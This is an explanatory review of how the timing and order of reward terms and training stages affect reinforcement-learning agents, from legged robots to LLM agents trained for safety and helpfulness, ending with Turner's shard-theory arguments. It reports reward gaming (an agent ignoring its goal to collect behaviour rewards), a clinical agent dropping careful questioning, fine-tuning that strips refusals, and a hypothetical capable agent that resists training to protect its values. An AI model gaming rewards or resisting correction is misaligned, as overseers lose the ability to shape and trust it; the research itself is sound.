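Value decomposition also makes it easier to change the weights on a schedule during training. The agent estimates each reward term separately and then multiplies the estimate by its weight, so its prediction of future falls stays valid when the weight on falling changes. An ordinary agent estimates only the weighted total, so its estimate goes out of date whenever a weight changes. However, influence describes only the present policy and doesn't show how the agent would behave after retraining with other weights.

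### Task terms first, behaviour terms later

Freitag and colleagues first train the agent only on reward terms that help it do the task. They then train it on the full reward, which adds terms for how it behaves, such as penalties for jerky movement. The replay buffer stores both rewards for every step, so in the second stage the agent can reuse its early experience with the new terms included.

Their original version, from 2024, switches stages once the agent's own value estimates have stayed above a threshold for 20,000 steps. The right threshold varies between tasks, and some runs never reached it. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, instead switch when the task reward stops improving. The reward is

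(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

where w is 0 in the first stage and then rises to its target over 200,000 steps.

They tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, four robot-arm tasks and a mobile robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles. The baselines were two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, trained on the full reward throughout. Averaged over both algorithms, with three training runs per setting, the results were:

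| Tasks | Measure | Full reward throughout | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Control tasks | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Mobile robot | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Robot arm, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Robot arm, w = 0.25 | Full reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |

In the control tasks, the behaviour term penalises large actions and makes up half of the full reward. The figures therefore imply that the average behaviour score fell from about 0.86 for the baseline agents to 0.79 for the two-stage agents, while the task score rose. This would be expected if many baseline agents hardly moved, because keeping still earns a perfect behaviour score. The figures don't show whether the two-stage agents' actions were as small as the task allows.

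The averages hide large differences between tasks. For SAC, the full rewards included these:

| Task | Full reward throughout | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning an object with a finger | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Running on four-legged-animal-like limbs ("cheetah") | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Running on two legs | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Pulling a cube with a tool | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Reaching an easy target | 0.92 | 0.91 |
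| Pulling a cube by hand | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Turning an object with a finger, easy version | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The gains were largest where the baseline never learned the task, and the 2024 experiments followed the same pattern. Training in two stages helped when an agent could learn the task without the penalty but the penalty interfered with learning. It made little difference to balancing a pole, which requires small actions anyway, and none where the agent failed even without a penalty. On the robot-arm tasks, when the behaviour terms had 75 per cent of the weight, both methods ended with almost no successes. In some of the 2024 runs, a policy that had worked in the first stage got worse in the second.

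The exact timing of the switch to the full reward mattered little in the 2026 tests. Switching after 250,000 steps did worse than switching later, but better than using the full reward throughout. Adding the behaviour terms all at once worked nearly as well as adding them gradually.

The two papers differ on how much the network trained in the first stage matters. In 2024, on three tasks, resetting the network at the switch substantially reduced performance, while emptying the replay buffer had little effect. Freitag and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from what the network had already learned. In 2026, on two tasks with two runs each, a reset disrupted training for a while, but the agents recovered to a similar final performance. This may be because the later version adds the penalties slowly, so the new network could relearn the task while they were still small. A fresh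 network did not clearly outperform the old one in either study, so on these tasks, early training did not impair the network's ability to learn the terms added later.

None of these behaviour terms is strictly a safety penalty. Freitag and colleagues left out a collision penalty for the mobile robot because in their trials it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policies. They also kept the reward for reaching the goal at full strength in both stages. When they let it shrink by the factor 1 − w, SAC earned more reward by collecting behaviour rewards and ignoring the goal. Changing the training order cannot fix this problem, because the final reward itself favours the wrong policy.

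### A case where the order made no difference

In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024) trained a simulated truck with a reward measured in euros. Crashing or leaving the road costs 1,000, the driver costs 50 an hour, and electricity costs 0.50 per kilowatt-hour. Reaching the destination earns 2.78, which leaves a profit of about 0.46 on an ideal trip.

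In the first of their three stages, the truck trained with the crash penalties and the driver's pay. The second stage added the energy cost, and the third added the revenue. They also tried a version that divides the driver's pay and the energy cost by the distance covered in each step, so that a truck no longer saves money by driving slowly.

| Training | Reached destination | Crashed or left the road | Average speed |
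|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: crash penalties and driver's pay | 44.8% | 13.5% | 11.4 m/s |
| Stage 2: energy cost added | 10.4% | 8.8% | 3.8 m/s |
| Stage 3: revenue added | 7.2% | 9.6% | 3.0 m/s |
| All terms from the start | 2.5% | 6.2% | 2.1 m/s |
| Three stages, costs divided by distance | 73.5% | 2.9% | 14.2 m/s |
| All terms from the start, costs divided by distance | 73.3% | 3.5% | 14.4 m/s |

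With the original costs, the truck learned to creep along until time ran out, and adding the revenue at the end did not change this. After the researchers rescaled the costs, staged and ordinary training gave almost the same result. With a similar reward and no stages, multiplying the revenue by 36 raised the success rate to 98.8 per cent, although multiplying it by 10 did not help. A designer whose agent does nothing should therefore check the relative size of the reward terms before building a schedule.

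### Robots that stand still

Reward functions for walking robots often include many penalties, because a gait that works in simulation can be jerky, wasteful or damaging on real hardware. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* that low penalties on joint torque and speed made ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot, move unnaturally, while high penalties made it stand still.

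They solved it by multiplying every cost except those for the main objective by a factor k, which starts at 0.3 and changes after each training iteration:

k ← k^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 moves it a little closer to 1. The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. Hwangbo and colleagues recommend choosing the starting value by watching the first hundred iterations and checking that the robot doesn't settle into standing. The finished policy ran at 1.5 metres per second on the real robot, up from a previous record of 1.2. Hwangbo and colleagues give no measured comparison with constant penalties, so the speed is evidence for their whole method and only indirectly for the schedule.

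Later projects use variations of the same method. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the penalties again led the agent to stand still, and multiplying them by a factor that rises slowly from 0 to 1 avoided this. *Shape Your Body* (2026) applies one such factor to 19 penalties.

Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, wanted Sony's robot dog aibo to walk more quietly because owners complained about its footsteps. When they trained with the full penalties from the start, the robot either learned to stay still, which makes no noise, or failed to settle on any policy. They therefore began with smaller noise penalties. Once the robot followed speed commands well enough, they multiplied the penalty for fast foot contact by five and doubled two others.

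In simulation, the quiet policy had an average foot contact speed of 0.12 metres per second, compared with 0.42 for a standard policy. The real robot was also quieter with this policy than with either of Sony's own controllers. The standard policy lacked the schedule, the noise penalties, and the new sensors and joint control, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. It does show that strengthening a penalty after the robot has learned to walk can still change its gait a lot. The quiet policy was the worst of those tested at climbing slopes.

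### Other ways to keep a beginner moving

Some designers keep the penalty unchanged and make the task easier at first. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) warns that an agent facing very hard tasks early may learn to stand in place to avoid falling. In that paper, the simulated humanoid trains on flat floors for 3,000 iterations, and the height of the steps then rises to 10 centimetres over the next 8,000. An agent early in training falls less often on a flat floor, so the same penalty discourages walking less.

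Another option is to change when the task reward is given. A robot rewarded at every step for matching a target speed must constantly trade speed against its movement penalties. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) instead rewards the robot at the end of the episode for reaching a target location. As long as the robot arrives in time, it can move gently without losing task reward. A robot that hasn't yet learned to reach the target still incurs larger penalties for walking than for standing, so this removes the conflict only once the robot has some skill.

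*Shape Your Body* also sets a floor of zero under the sum of most of its reward terms. These terms therefore cannot make the reward for a step negative, so the robot has no incentive to end an episode early to avoid them. But once the sum reaches the floor, further violations add no penalty.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent a positive incentive inside the safe region and gradually turns it into a penalty as the agent crosses the boundary. If such an incentive is too strong, the agent may avoid so much risk that it never reaches its goal.

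A small constant penalty is sometimes enough to reduce safety violations without sacrificing performance. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes chatbots trained with GRPO on a reward for nine therapy skills minus a penalty for unsafe answers. A penalty weight of 0.1 preserved the gains in skill and gave a violation rate of 0.13, compared with 0.43 without a penalty. Weights of 0.2 and 1 often made the total reward negative early in training, destabilised the updates and restricted exploration too much. A negative total is harmless in itself because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the larger penalties probably caused these problems by outweighing the differences in skill between answers. The researchers did not try raising the weight later in training, which might have reduced violations further.

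### What it costs to wait

While a penalty is weak, the agent does what the penalty is meant to prevent. An untrained courier breaks a vase in every second run, so it could break 500 vases in 1,000 practice runs. The agent also forms habits. The courier that had come to prefer the short route needed 1,350 updates to reach an even split between routes after w rose to 12. At one run per update, that breaks about 250 more vases. The designer therefore has to raise the penalty late enough that the courier keeps moving, but preferably before the short route becomes a habit.

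Most robotics researchers avoid the damage by training in simulation, where falls don't break hardware. Hwangbo and colleagues simulated nine days of walking in four hours of computing. But this approach works only for harms that both the simulator and the reward can represent. When the team trained ANYmal to get up after a fall, they found it hard to write penalties for problems such as violent impacts and fast-swinging legs, and had to revise the reward several times.

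A designer can also start with an agent that is already competent. If the courier first learns to imitate demonstrations of the long route, it can face the full penalty from its first run. At w = 12 the long route returns 6 and wandering returns −5, so moving returns more on average than stopping if the imitation succeeds in more than 45 per cent of runs. The demonstrations also give the courier a safe initial habit.

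*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related approach for a simulated quadrotor. To avoid poor early exploration, the researchers gave the agent a policy that could already follow a flight path before adding penalties for leaving the safe region. This solves the problem of new agents that don't move, but the policy was trained on the task alone, so the earlier training is no safer. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a safe policy learned from stored data. On a real race car, the method improved performance while keeping within the safety constraint throughout learning, but it needs suitable data before training starts.

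When an agent must learn from scratch, penalty weights can depend on how well it performs rather than how long it has trained. In *GeCCo* (2025), a legged robot moves up a level when it completes at least ten stages of its task in an episode, and down a level when it completes fewer than five. The penalties start at zero and grow with the level, so a robot that gets worse at the task receives lighter penalties while it recovers. Bahrpeyma describes a system in which a teacher program adjusts the weights of auxiliary rewards to the learner's current ability. The system outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle, but it offers no guarantee about the final policy.

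A penalty weight that responds only to violations can rise too soon. In the earlier courier example, the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and grows by six times the excess over a 5 per cent breakage limit. A wandering robot breaks vases in half its runs, so the first update would raise the multiplier to 2.7, which is high enough that an untrained robot does better by stopping.

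## Safety training before or after other training

Developers often train a language model on one objective at a time. When a new stage begins, the old objective usually drops out, unlike the existing terms in a composite reward when a new term is added. The courier robot that gets a late vase penalty still earns 10 for each delivery, but a model that moves from safety training to helpfulness training receives no further reward for safety. Because the earlier reward is gone, early learning is harder to retain in stage experiments than in experiments with a composite reward, and a late objective is easier to learn.

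The later stage of training can damage what the model learned earlier, which is called forgetting. The earlier stage can also limit how much the model learns from the later one. Running the same two stages in both orders helps to separate these effects.

### Safety and helpfulness in agents that use tools

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) in both orders. Plaut tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools such as a patient records system. One language model simulates the tools' responses, and another gives each run separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

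Most of the requests are legitimate, so refusing them is rarely right. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin but doesn't give the new dose. The original Qwen model guessed a dose and changed the record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

All four models had already received safety training from their developers, but they still behaved unsafely on these tasks, usually by acting at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore added a new stage of safety training and tested whether its effects lasted through a later stage of helpfulness training. Both stages used DPO on pairs of runs whose scores differed by at least 2 points on the chosen measure. Plaut used half the tasks for training and half for testing. Two models served as evaluators, and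 when one evaluator's scores were used to train a model, the other evaluator always gave that model its final scores.

Averaged over the four models and both evaluators, the results with the weaker of two drift penalties (β = 0.05) were:

| Added training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
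| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut defines the persistence of safety training as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

where "both stages" means safety first. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training wiped out the gain, and 1 means that it did no damage. The table gives (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or about 84 per cent. The average was also 84 per cent with the stronger drift penalty, although single models ranged from 64 to 105 per cent.

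Helpfulness training did not last as safety training did. When it came first, only 11 per cent of its effect remained after safety training at β = 0.05, and 4 per cent at β = 0.1. The models ended close to those trained on safety alone, so training on helpfulness first did not keep them from learning safety. The order hardly affected final safety, which was 2.24 when safety training came first and 2.13 when it came last. With the stronger drift penalty (β = 0.1), the figures were 2.05 and 2.12 respectively.

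The helpfulness training may have been too weak to undo anything, which would also explain the 84 per cent. On its own, it left the average helpfulness score unchanged at about 2.2. The original models were already fairly helpful and had little room to improve, but the safety-trained models had plenty, and their score rose only from 1.48 to 1.62. Either the safety habits resisted change or the models learned very little from the helpfulness data, and the experiment does not show which. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but has not ruled it out.

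DPO's drift penalty is another possible explanation, because it discouraged the second stage from moving the model away from its safety-trained version. Plaut replies that the same penalty discouraged the first stage from moving the model away from its original version, yet that stage still changed the model far more.

Training on both objectives at once produced another compromise between safety and helpfulness. Across all the training configurations, models that gained safety lost helpfulness roughly in proportion. A better policy exists, since GPT-5.1, one of the models that supplied the example runs, averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety. Joint training may have failed to find a better policy because it had too little data. The joint sets had 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while the others had more than 10,000 each.

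### Where later training weakened refusals

Earlier work on chatbots suggests the opposite. As Plaut recounts, Qi and colleagues removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on a small number of adversarial examples, and Zhan and colleagues did the same to GPT-4. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

In those studies, safety means refusing harmful requests, and the adversarial examples teach the model to comply with them. In ToolEmu, an agent that stops to ask the user a question typically scores 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training does much less to discourage asking. Plaut suggests that this overlap between the two objectives explains the difference.

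The overlap does not explain everything, because refusals weakened even after training on harmless data, which doesn't teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Zhan and another group of colleagues also found that ordinary helpfulness training made search agents less safe. A developer who has trained a model to refuse should therefore not assume that Plaut's 84 per cent figure will hold for that model.

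### Two orders in four preference settings

If forgetting depends on how the objectives relate to each other, the same training method should cause it for some pairs of objectives and not for others. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, using DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They took two objectives from each of four public preference datasets and trained on them in both orders.

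They measured DPO's margin in favour of the preferred answer, always relative to the original model. They also measured accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, so 50 per cent means no overall change from the original model. The table shows what the second stage did to the objective from the first:

| Data | First stage | Second stage | Margin of the first objective | Accuracy of the first objective |
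|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
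| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell by 24 per cent after helpfulness training, and the helpfulness margin fell by 69 per cent after harmlessness training. As in Plaut's experiment, safety was more durable than helpfulness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which distinguishes harmless from harmful answers much more sharply, harmlessness grew slightly stronger during helpfulness training. Honesty and instruction-following helped each other whichever was trained first.

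In one row, the average helpfulness margin on PKU-SafeRLHF doubled while accuracy fell by ten points. This can happen when a few pairs gain a lot and many lose a little. For example, if the margins of three pairs change from 1, 1 and 1 to −1, −1 and 8, the average doubles and accuracy drops from 100 to 33 per cent. Accuracy is the better guide here for anyone who wants reliable behaviour.

In the same experiment, helpfulness on HH-RLHF reached 66.1 per cent when the model learned it first and 57.8 per cent when it learned it second. The model learned each objective at least as fast when it came second, but from a worse starting point. Harmlessness training had pushed helpfulness down to 38.1 per cent, so the second stage raised it by 19.7 points, compared with 16.1 when helpfulness came first. Harmlessness rose by 17.0 points when it came first and 18.6 when it came second. Each stage made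 only one pass through its data, so a longer second stage might have closed the gap in final scores.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safety signal was strong, the order of training made little difference. Harmlessness reached 95.6 per cent when it was trained first and 95.4 per cent when it was trained second.

### Updates at right angles

Forgetting might happen because each update for the new objective directly reverses the old one. To test this, Bhandari and colleagues compared the direction of the second-stage updates with the direction that would change the model most for the first objective. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they agree, −1 if they are opposed and 0 if they are at right angles. For a small step, the effect on the old objective is approximately

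step length × slope of the old objective × cosine

The average cosines in the eight runs lay between −0.007 and 0.028, or angles of 88 to 90.4 degrees. At −0.007, a step harms the old objective less than 1 per cent as much as a step of the same length pointing directly against it.

This is evidence against the idea that helpfulness and harmlessness training constantly work against each other. Drift could still occur over a long training run, just as someone who sets off straight across a hillside stays level at first but eventually climbs or descends as the ground curves. The size of the parameter change also does not predict how much the model forgets. The second stage changed the trained parameters most on UltraFeedback, by 16 per cent of their size, yet the model forgot nothing there.

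This measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because estimates from small batches of data are noisy, and noise pushes the angle between two estimates towards 90 degrees even if the underlying directions conflict somewhat. Bhandari and colleagues took only five to eight measurements per run, covering only the parameters they trained, and call the evidence suggestive.

Results from reinforcement learning suggest that models lose earlier skills partly because new updates work against what they learned before. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found frequent conflicts between the updates for chat and for mathematics when they trained a Llama model on both at once. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, recorded the main directions in which each training stage had changed a model. In later stages, they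 shrank the part of every update that pointed against those directions to a fifth of its size. The average loss on earlier skills was 0.7 points with this change and 2.1 points without it.

### What DPO with small adapters can show

Plaut, like Bhandari and colleagues, trained only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a frozen network. Bhandari and colleagues' adapters amounted to about 1 per cent of the model. Plaut got similar results with larger adapters, with safety persistence of 80 and 92 per cent at the two drift penalties, but neither study trained a whole network.

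The choice of DPO matters more for the question of early dominance, because DPO shows the model both answers in every pair, however unlikely the model is to write them. The courier robot that had settled on the short route learned slowly because it hardly ever tried the long one. A model trained with DPO can't get stuck in that way, so its success in learning safety late is weak evidence about an agent that has to find the safe behaviour for itself. Testing such an agent requires reinforcement learning in the later stage.

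### A clinical agent that stopped asking questions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical language model, MedGemma 4B, in simulated clinics. In one task, the agent handles a request for a repeat prescription. It can ask about findings such as declining kidney function, then must approve, change, deny or escalate the request. The reward is the value of the final action for that patient, minus 0.03 for each question. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81.

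The agent first learned by imitating example conversations with careful questioning. It then trained with GRPO, either on this reward alone or with a bonus for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. The bonus did not count in the test scores:

| Training | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Imitation | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
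| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with the bonus | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average reward by training the agent to ask fewer questions, but it made the agent worse on high-risk patients than the untrained model. The average didn't reflect this decline because only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk. The decline lowered the average by about 0.02, while asking 1.5 fewer questions added 0.045 per case. Early in training, high-risk performance was 0.205 with the bonus and −0.007 without it, but the benefit disappeared as training went on.

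Here, the agent lost the safe behaviour it had learned first because the later reward was higher without it. The same problem appeared without an imitation stage in a second task, diagnosing chest and abdominal pain. GRPO raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.285 over three training runs, but the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8 and the reward on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. With the bonus, the average reward rose to 0.313 and the high-risk reward barely changed, at 0.157. However, that task had only two high-risk test cases, and the prescription results come from a single training run. The patients are simulated, and Murphy and Saenz set the value of each action by hand.

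The bonus also needed careful weighting. In a third task, where the agent chooses a dose of blood thinner, the ideal policy asks about 2.8 questions. The agent asked 1.2 with a bonus weight of 0.03, 2.7 with a weight of 0.1 and 4.1 with a weight of 0.2.

Murphy and Saenz also tried using reinforcement learning to repair a gap left by the first stage. They removed 70 per cent of the high-risk examples from the imitation data for the diagnosis task. The resulting agent averaged −0.285 on high-risk cases, but in every such case at least one of 12 attempts came close to the ideal result. GRPO with the bonus raised the average to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases with at least one near-ideal attempt fell to 14 per cent. The agent learned to avoid the worst outcomes in an easier way and followed the proper procedure less often. One would expect this if learning favours behaviour the agent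 already produces often.

### Reinforcement learning one domain at a time

The cleanest comparisons of order in reinforcement learning come from subjects such as mathematics and science, not from safety. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. For two of these domains, the test accuracies were:

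| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| That domain only | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

Training on mathematics first gave better results in both subjects. When science came first, the model forgot much of its science and learned less mathematics than it would have without the science training.

The researchers tested all 12 ordered pairs of domains, so forgetting can be compared with crowding out. On average, forgetting lowered scores on the earlier domain by 2.3 points, and crowding out lowered scores on the later domain by 1.2 points. Both averages come mainly from a few pairs with large drops. In 5 of the 12 pairs, training on the earlier domain slightly improved scores on the later one.

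Longer sequences can do more harm. When logic came last, after science and mathematics, the network scored only 63.8 per cent on it, compared with 88.1 per cent when trained on logic alone. This gap is the largest sign of crowding out in these stage experiments. The network had the capacity to learn all three subjects, because training on them together brought it to 95.4 per cent in logic, 80.4 per cent in mathematics and 40.0 per cent in science. It isn't clear whether more logic training at the end would have closed the gap.

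Cai and colleagues offer a possible cause. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and general chat in both orders. When mathematics came first, the final chat score was 9.6 points below that of a model trained only on chat. When chat came first, the final mathematics score was 1.3 points below that of a model trained only on mathematics. Mathematics training had lowered the model's entropy, so its answers varied less and the chat stage had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Chat training raised entropy, so the model could explore more in the next stage. However, the model forgot much more chat when mathematics came second than it forgot mathematics when chat came second.

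This suggests that the danger for a late safety stage is a first stage that narrows the model's behaviour. Safety training on stock refusals could itself be such a stage, though none of these studies tested that.

Zhang and colleagues found milder effects. They trained a Qwen3 model on following instructions, then chat, then mathematics. The instruction score rose from 28.7 to 38.6 during its own stage and ended at 36.7, so about four fifths of the gain survived the two later stages. Chat scored 43.4 when trained second, compared with 45.1 when trained alone, and mathematics scored slightly higher when trained last than when trained alone. When they swapped chat and mathematics, each scored higher in the order that put it last, and the overall average stayed the same, at 48.3.

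### How developers choose the order

NVIDIA trains its Nemotron-Cascade models in a sequence of reinforcement learning stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) argues that such stages resist forgetting, partly because reinforcement learning rewards good results without requiring the model to copy exact answers. It makes an exception for rewards that sharply conflict on similar prompts, such as one for short answers and one for detailed reasoning. Safety and helpfulness rewards could easily conflict in this way. At least under DPO, however, forgetting can also occur when the prompts differ. In the HH-RLHF experiment, fewer than 1 per cent of prompts overlapped, yet performance on both objectives fell.

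In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instruction-following training first because it can damage the qualities that people prefer in an answer, while later training on human preferences hardly affects instruction-following. They say that no single order suits every model, and they changed theirs after improving the training data. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) applies a similar rule to models trained in several social environments. It measures how each stage affects the others, then schedules the destructive stages before those that teach the skills they would overwrite.

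Under this rule, safety training should come after any stage known to damage its effects, whereas it would come before such stages if early objectives always dominated. A developer can also repair losses afterwards. NVIDIA's team kept the best version of the model for each skill and trained the current model to match that version's token probabilities. When they did this for mathematics alone, the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the earlier version. The model could therefore recover what it had forgotten, but this required a saved copy that still had the skill and a test that revealed the decline.

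## Whether early rewards fix an agent's lasting goals

A courier robot that always takes the long route around some vases may be trying to protect them, or it may only be avoiding the penalty for breaking them. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases while the penalty applies, and would differ only once nobody checks for breakages. Experiments on the order of training stages measure behaviour, so they can't distinguish between these motives. The claim that early rewards give an agent lasting goals, which later penalties restrain without changing, is about motives, and until recently it rested almost entirely on argument.

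### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the usual textbook description of a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximise its reward. He argues that in policy-gradient training, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded actions in similar situations but need not want reward, or even have a concept of it.

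Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts litter in a bin. As the robot works, its network processes litter, bins and arm movements, and the updates from each reward strengthen that processing. Later the robot learns that the button produces the reward. It could press the button itself, but no update has strengthened button-pressing, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to do so.

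Convergence proofs such as Mei and colleagues' seem to suggest that early rewards don't fix an agent's lasting goals, because they show that training reaches the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that real agents never explore enough for such proofs to apply. A person whose brain had to sample every action would end up addicted to drugs, and a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

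Turner also argues that training doesn't have to produce reward-seekers just because it selects for high reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

The essay deals with model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and Turner had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. Turner also expects capable agents to value reward to some extent, and makes a concession that matters for the later debate. If the training tasks are varied, each one strengthens its own habits only occasionally, while all of them could strengthen a habit of thinking about reward.

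Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, describes the values that such training would produce. A shard is a learned influence on an agent's decisions, and it becomes active in particular situations. A courier might have one shard that draws it towards a door when it is carrying a parcel, and another that slows it down near glass. The courier's values are all of its shards together, and no single shard has to match the reward function.

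### How early values could dominate

If values form this way, the order of rewards could matter a lot. Early rewards would form values that steer the agent's later experiences. Because the agent would already earn most of the available reward by acting on those values, later signals would have less to reinforce. A late penalty would then produce only a shallow restraint.

Turner sets out most of this reasoning in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a hypothetical account of training an AI system to value diamonds. The system starts with broad knowledge of the world and some ability to imitate human behaviour. Trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds, and later for solving mazes or winning chess games that end with a diamond nearby.

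The first updates strengthen something like "if a diamond is near, approach it", because the network already has a concept of diamonds. To keep it from learning to approach anything shiny, the trainers swap in other objects and penalise it for approaching those. They do this before the network understands its own training, when it can't yet behave well just to protect its existing values. In this story, the early penalties therefore help to define the value.

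The claim about experience is well supported. A policy-gradient agent learns from its own attempts, and the toy models of early dominance show that a habit can keep a better behaviour rare for a long time. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point to motives, since a reward can strengthen only the motives behind the attempts a model actually makes. It also argues that the greatest risk comes from the reinforcement learning stage, because instruction-tuned models begin that stage with reasonably good values.

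The claim that later signals have less to reinforce is weaker. In Turner's story, the system reaches the end of a maze because it values diamonds, so the update strengthens that value. A rival concept that would have led to the same actions stays weak because it adds nothing to the decision. But the diamond value persists only because every reward comes with a diamond.

A late penalty can change which action earns the most reward. When the vase penalty rises from 1 to 20, the short route's expected return falls from 7.8 to 4, while the long route still returns 6. A robot that values fast deliveries now loses reward, on average, each time it takes the short route, and whenever it tries the long route, the update makes it more likely to choose that route again. Early values are therefore somewhat protected against redundant competing values, but much less against a penalty they keep incurring.

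Turner adds that a very capable agent, once it understands how training changes it, would avoid plans that weaken its interest in diamonds, because a changed agent would produce fewer of them. Such an agent could deliberately keep a penalty from working. This requires foresight and self-knowledge that a courier robot lacks, and the diamond story gives no experimental evidence for it.

### Prohibitions and positive values

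The remaining claim is that a late penalty leaves only a shallow restraint. *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, by Turner, argues that restraints are shallow whenever they are learned. Turner's example of a positive value is a baby's liking for juice. The baby first learns to drink juice that is in front of it. Later it turns, sees juice nearby and drinks, which strengthens the turning. Later still it wanders from farther away until it reaches juice, and learns to navigate. Each new behavior leads to situations where the earlier ones work, so the value develops into a capacity for planning.

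A learned rule against killing people has no such chain. It blocks an action and perhaps gains a little strength because the agent avoided a penalty, but it doesn't steer the agent towards any particular outcome. The agent's other values keep developing, and the agent may find plans that serve them and cause deaths without activating the rule. Turner concludes that designers should instil a wish to protect people instead.

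A commenter replied that learning depends on how much the agent's choices affect the outcome. Whether a thirsty baby gets nearby juice depends on what it does, so it can learn from the results. Most agents kill nobody whatever they do, so they get no contrasting outcomes to learn from. Positive values can stall for the same reason. Someone who always carries a juice dispenser has nothing more to learn about getting juice, and neither does someone in a desert without any.

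If a courier breaks a vase with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when it breaks one in half of its runs and about 0.001 when it breaks one in a thousand runs. Once the courier has learned to avoid breaking vases, the penalty therefore provides much less training signal. A nearly mastered task term saturates in the same way.

A prohibition and a positive value can train an agent in the same way. If the courier robot gets a bonus of 20 for each run without a breakage, instead of a penalty of 20 for each run with one, every run scores exactly 20 more. The policy-gradient update subtracts the average return, which removes this constant difference, so the two rules train the robot identically.

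To teach protection in Turner's sense, the designer would have to reward a different event, such as moving a vase away from the edge of a table. That reward gives the robot a skill to develop, but also a reason to put vases on the edge first. Another commenter made the general point that an agent has reason to create choices from which it can gain and to avoid choices from which it can only lose. A prohibition is harder to exploit because the agent can only lose from it, and it may generalize less for the same reason.

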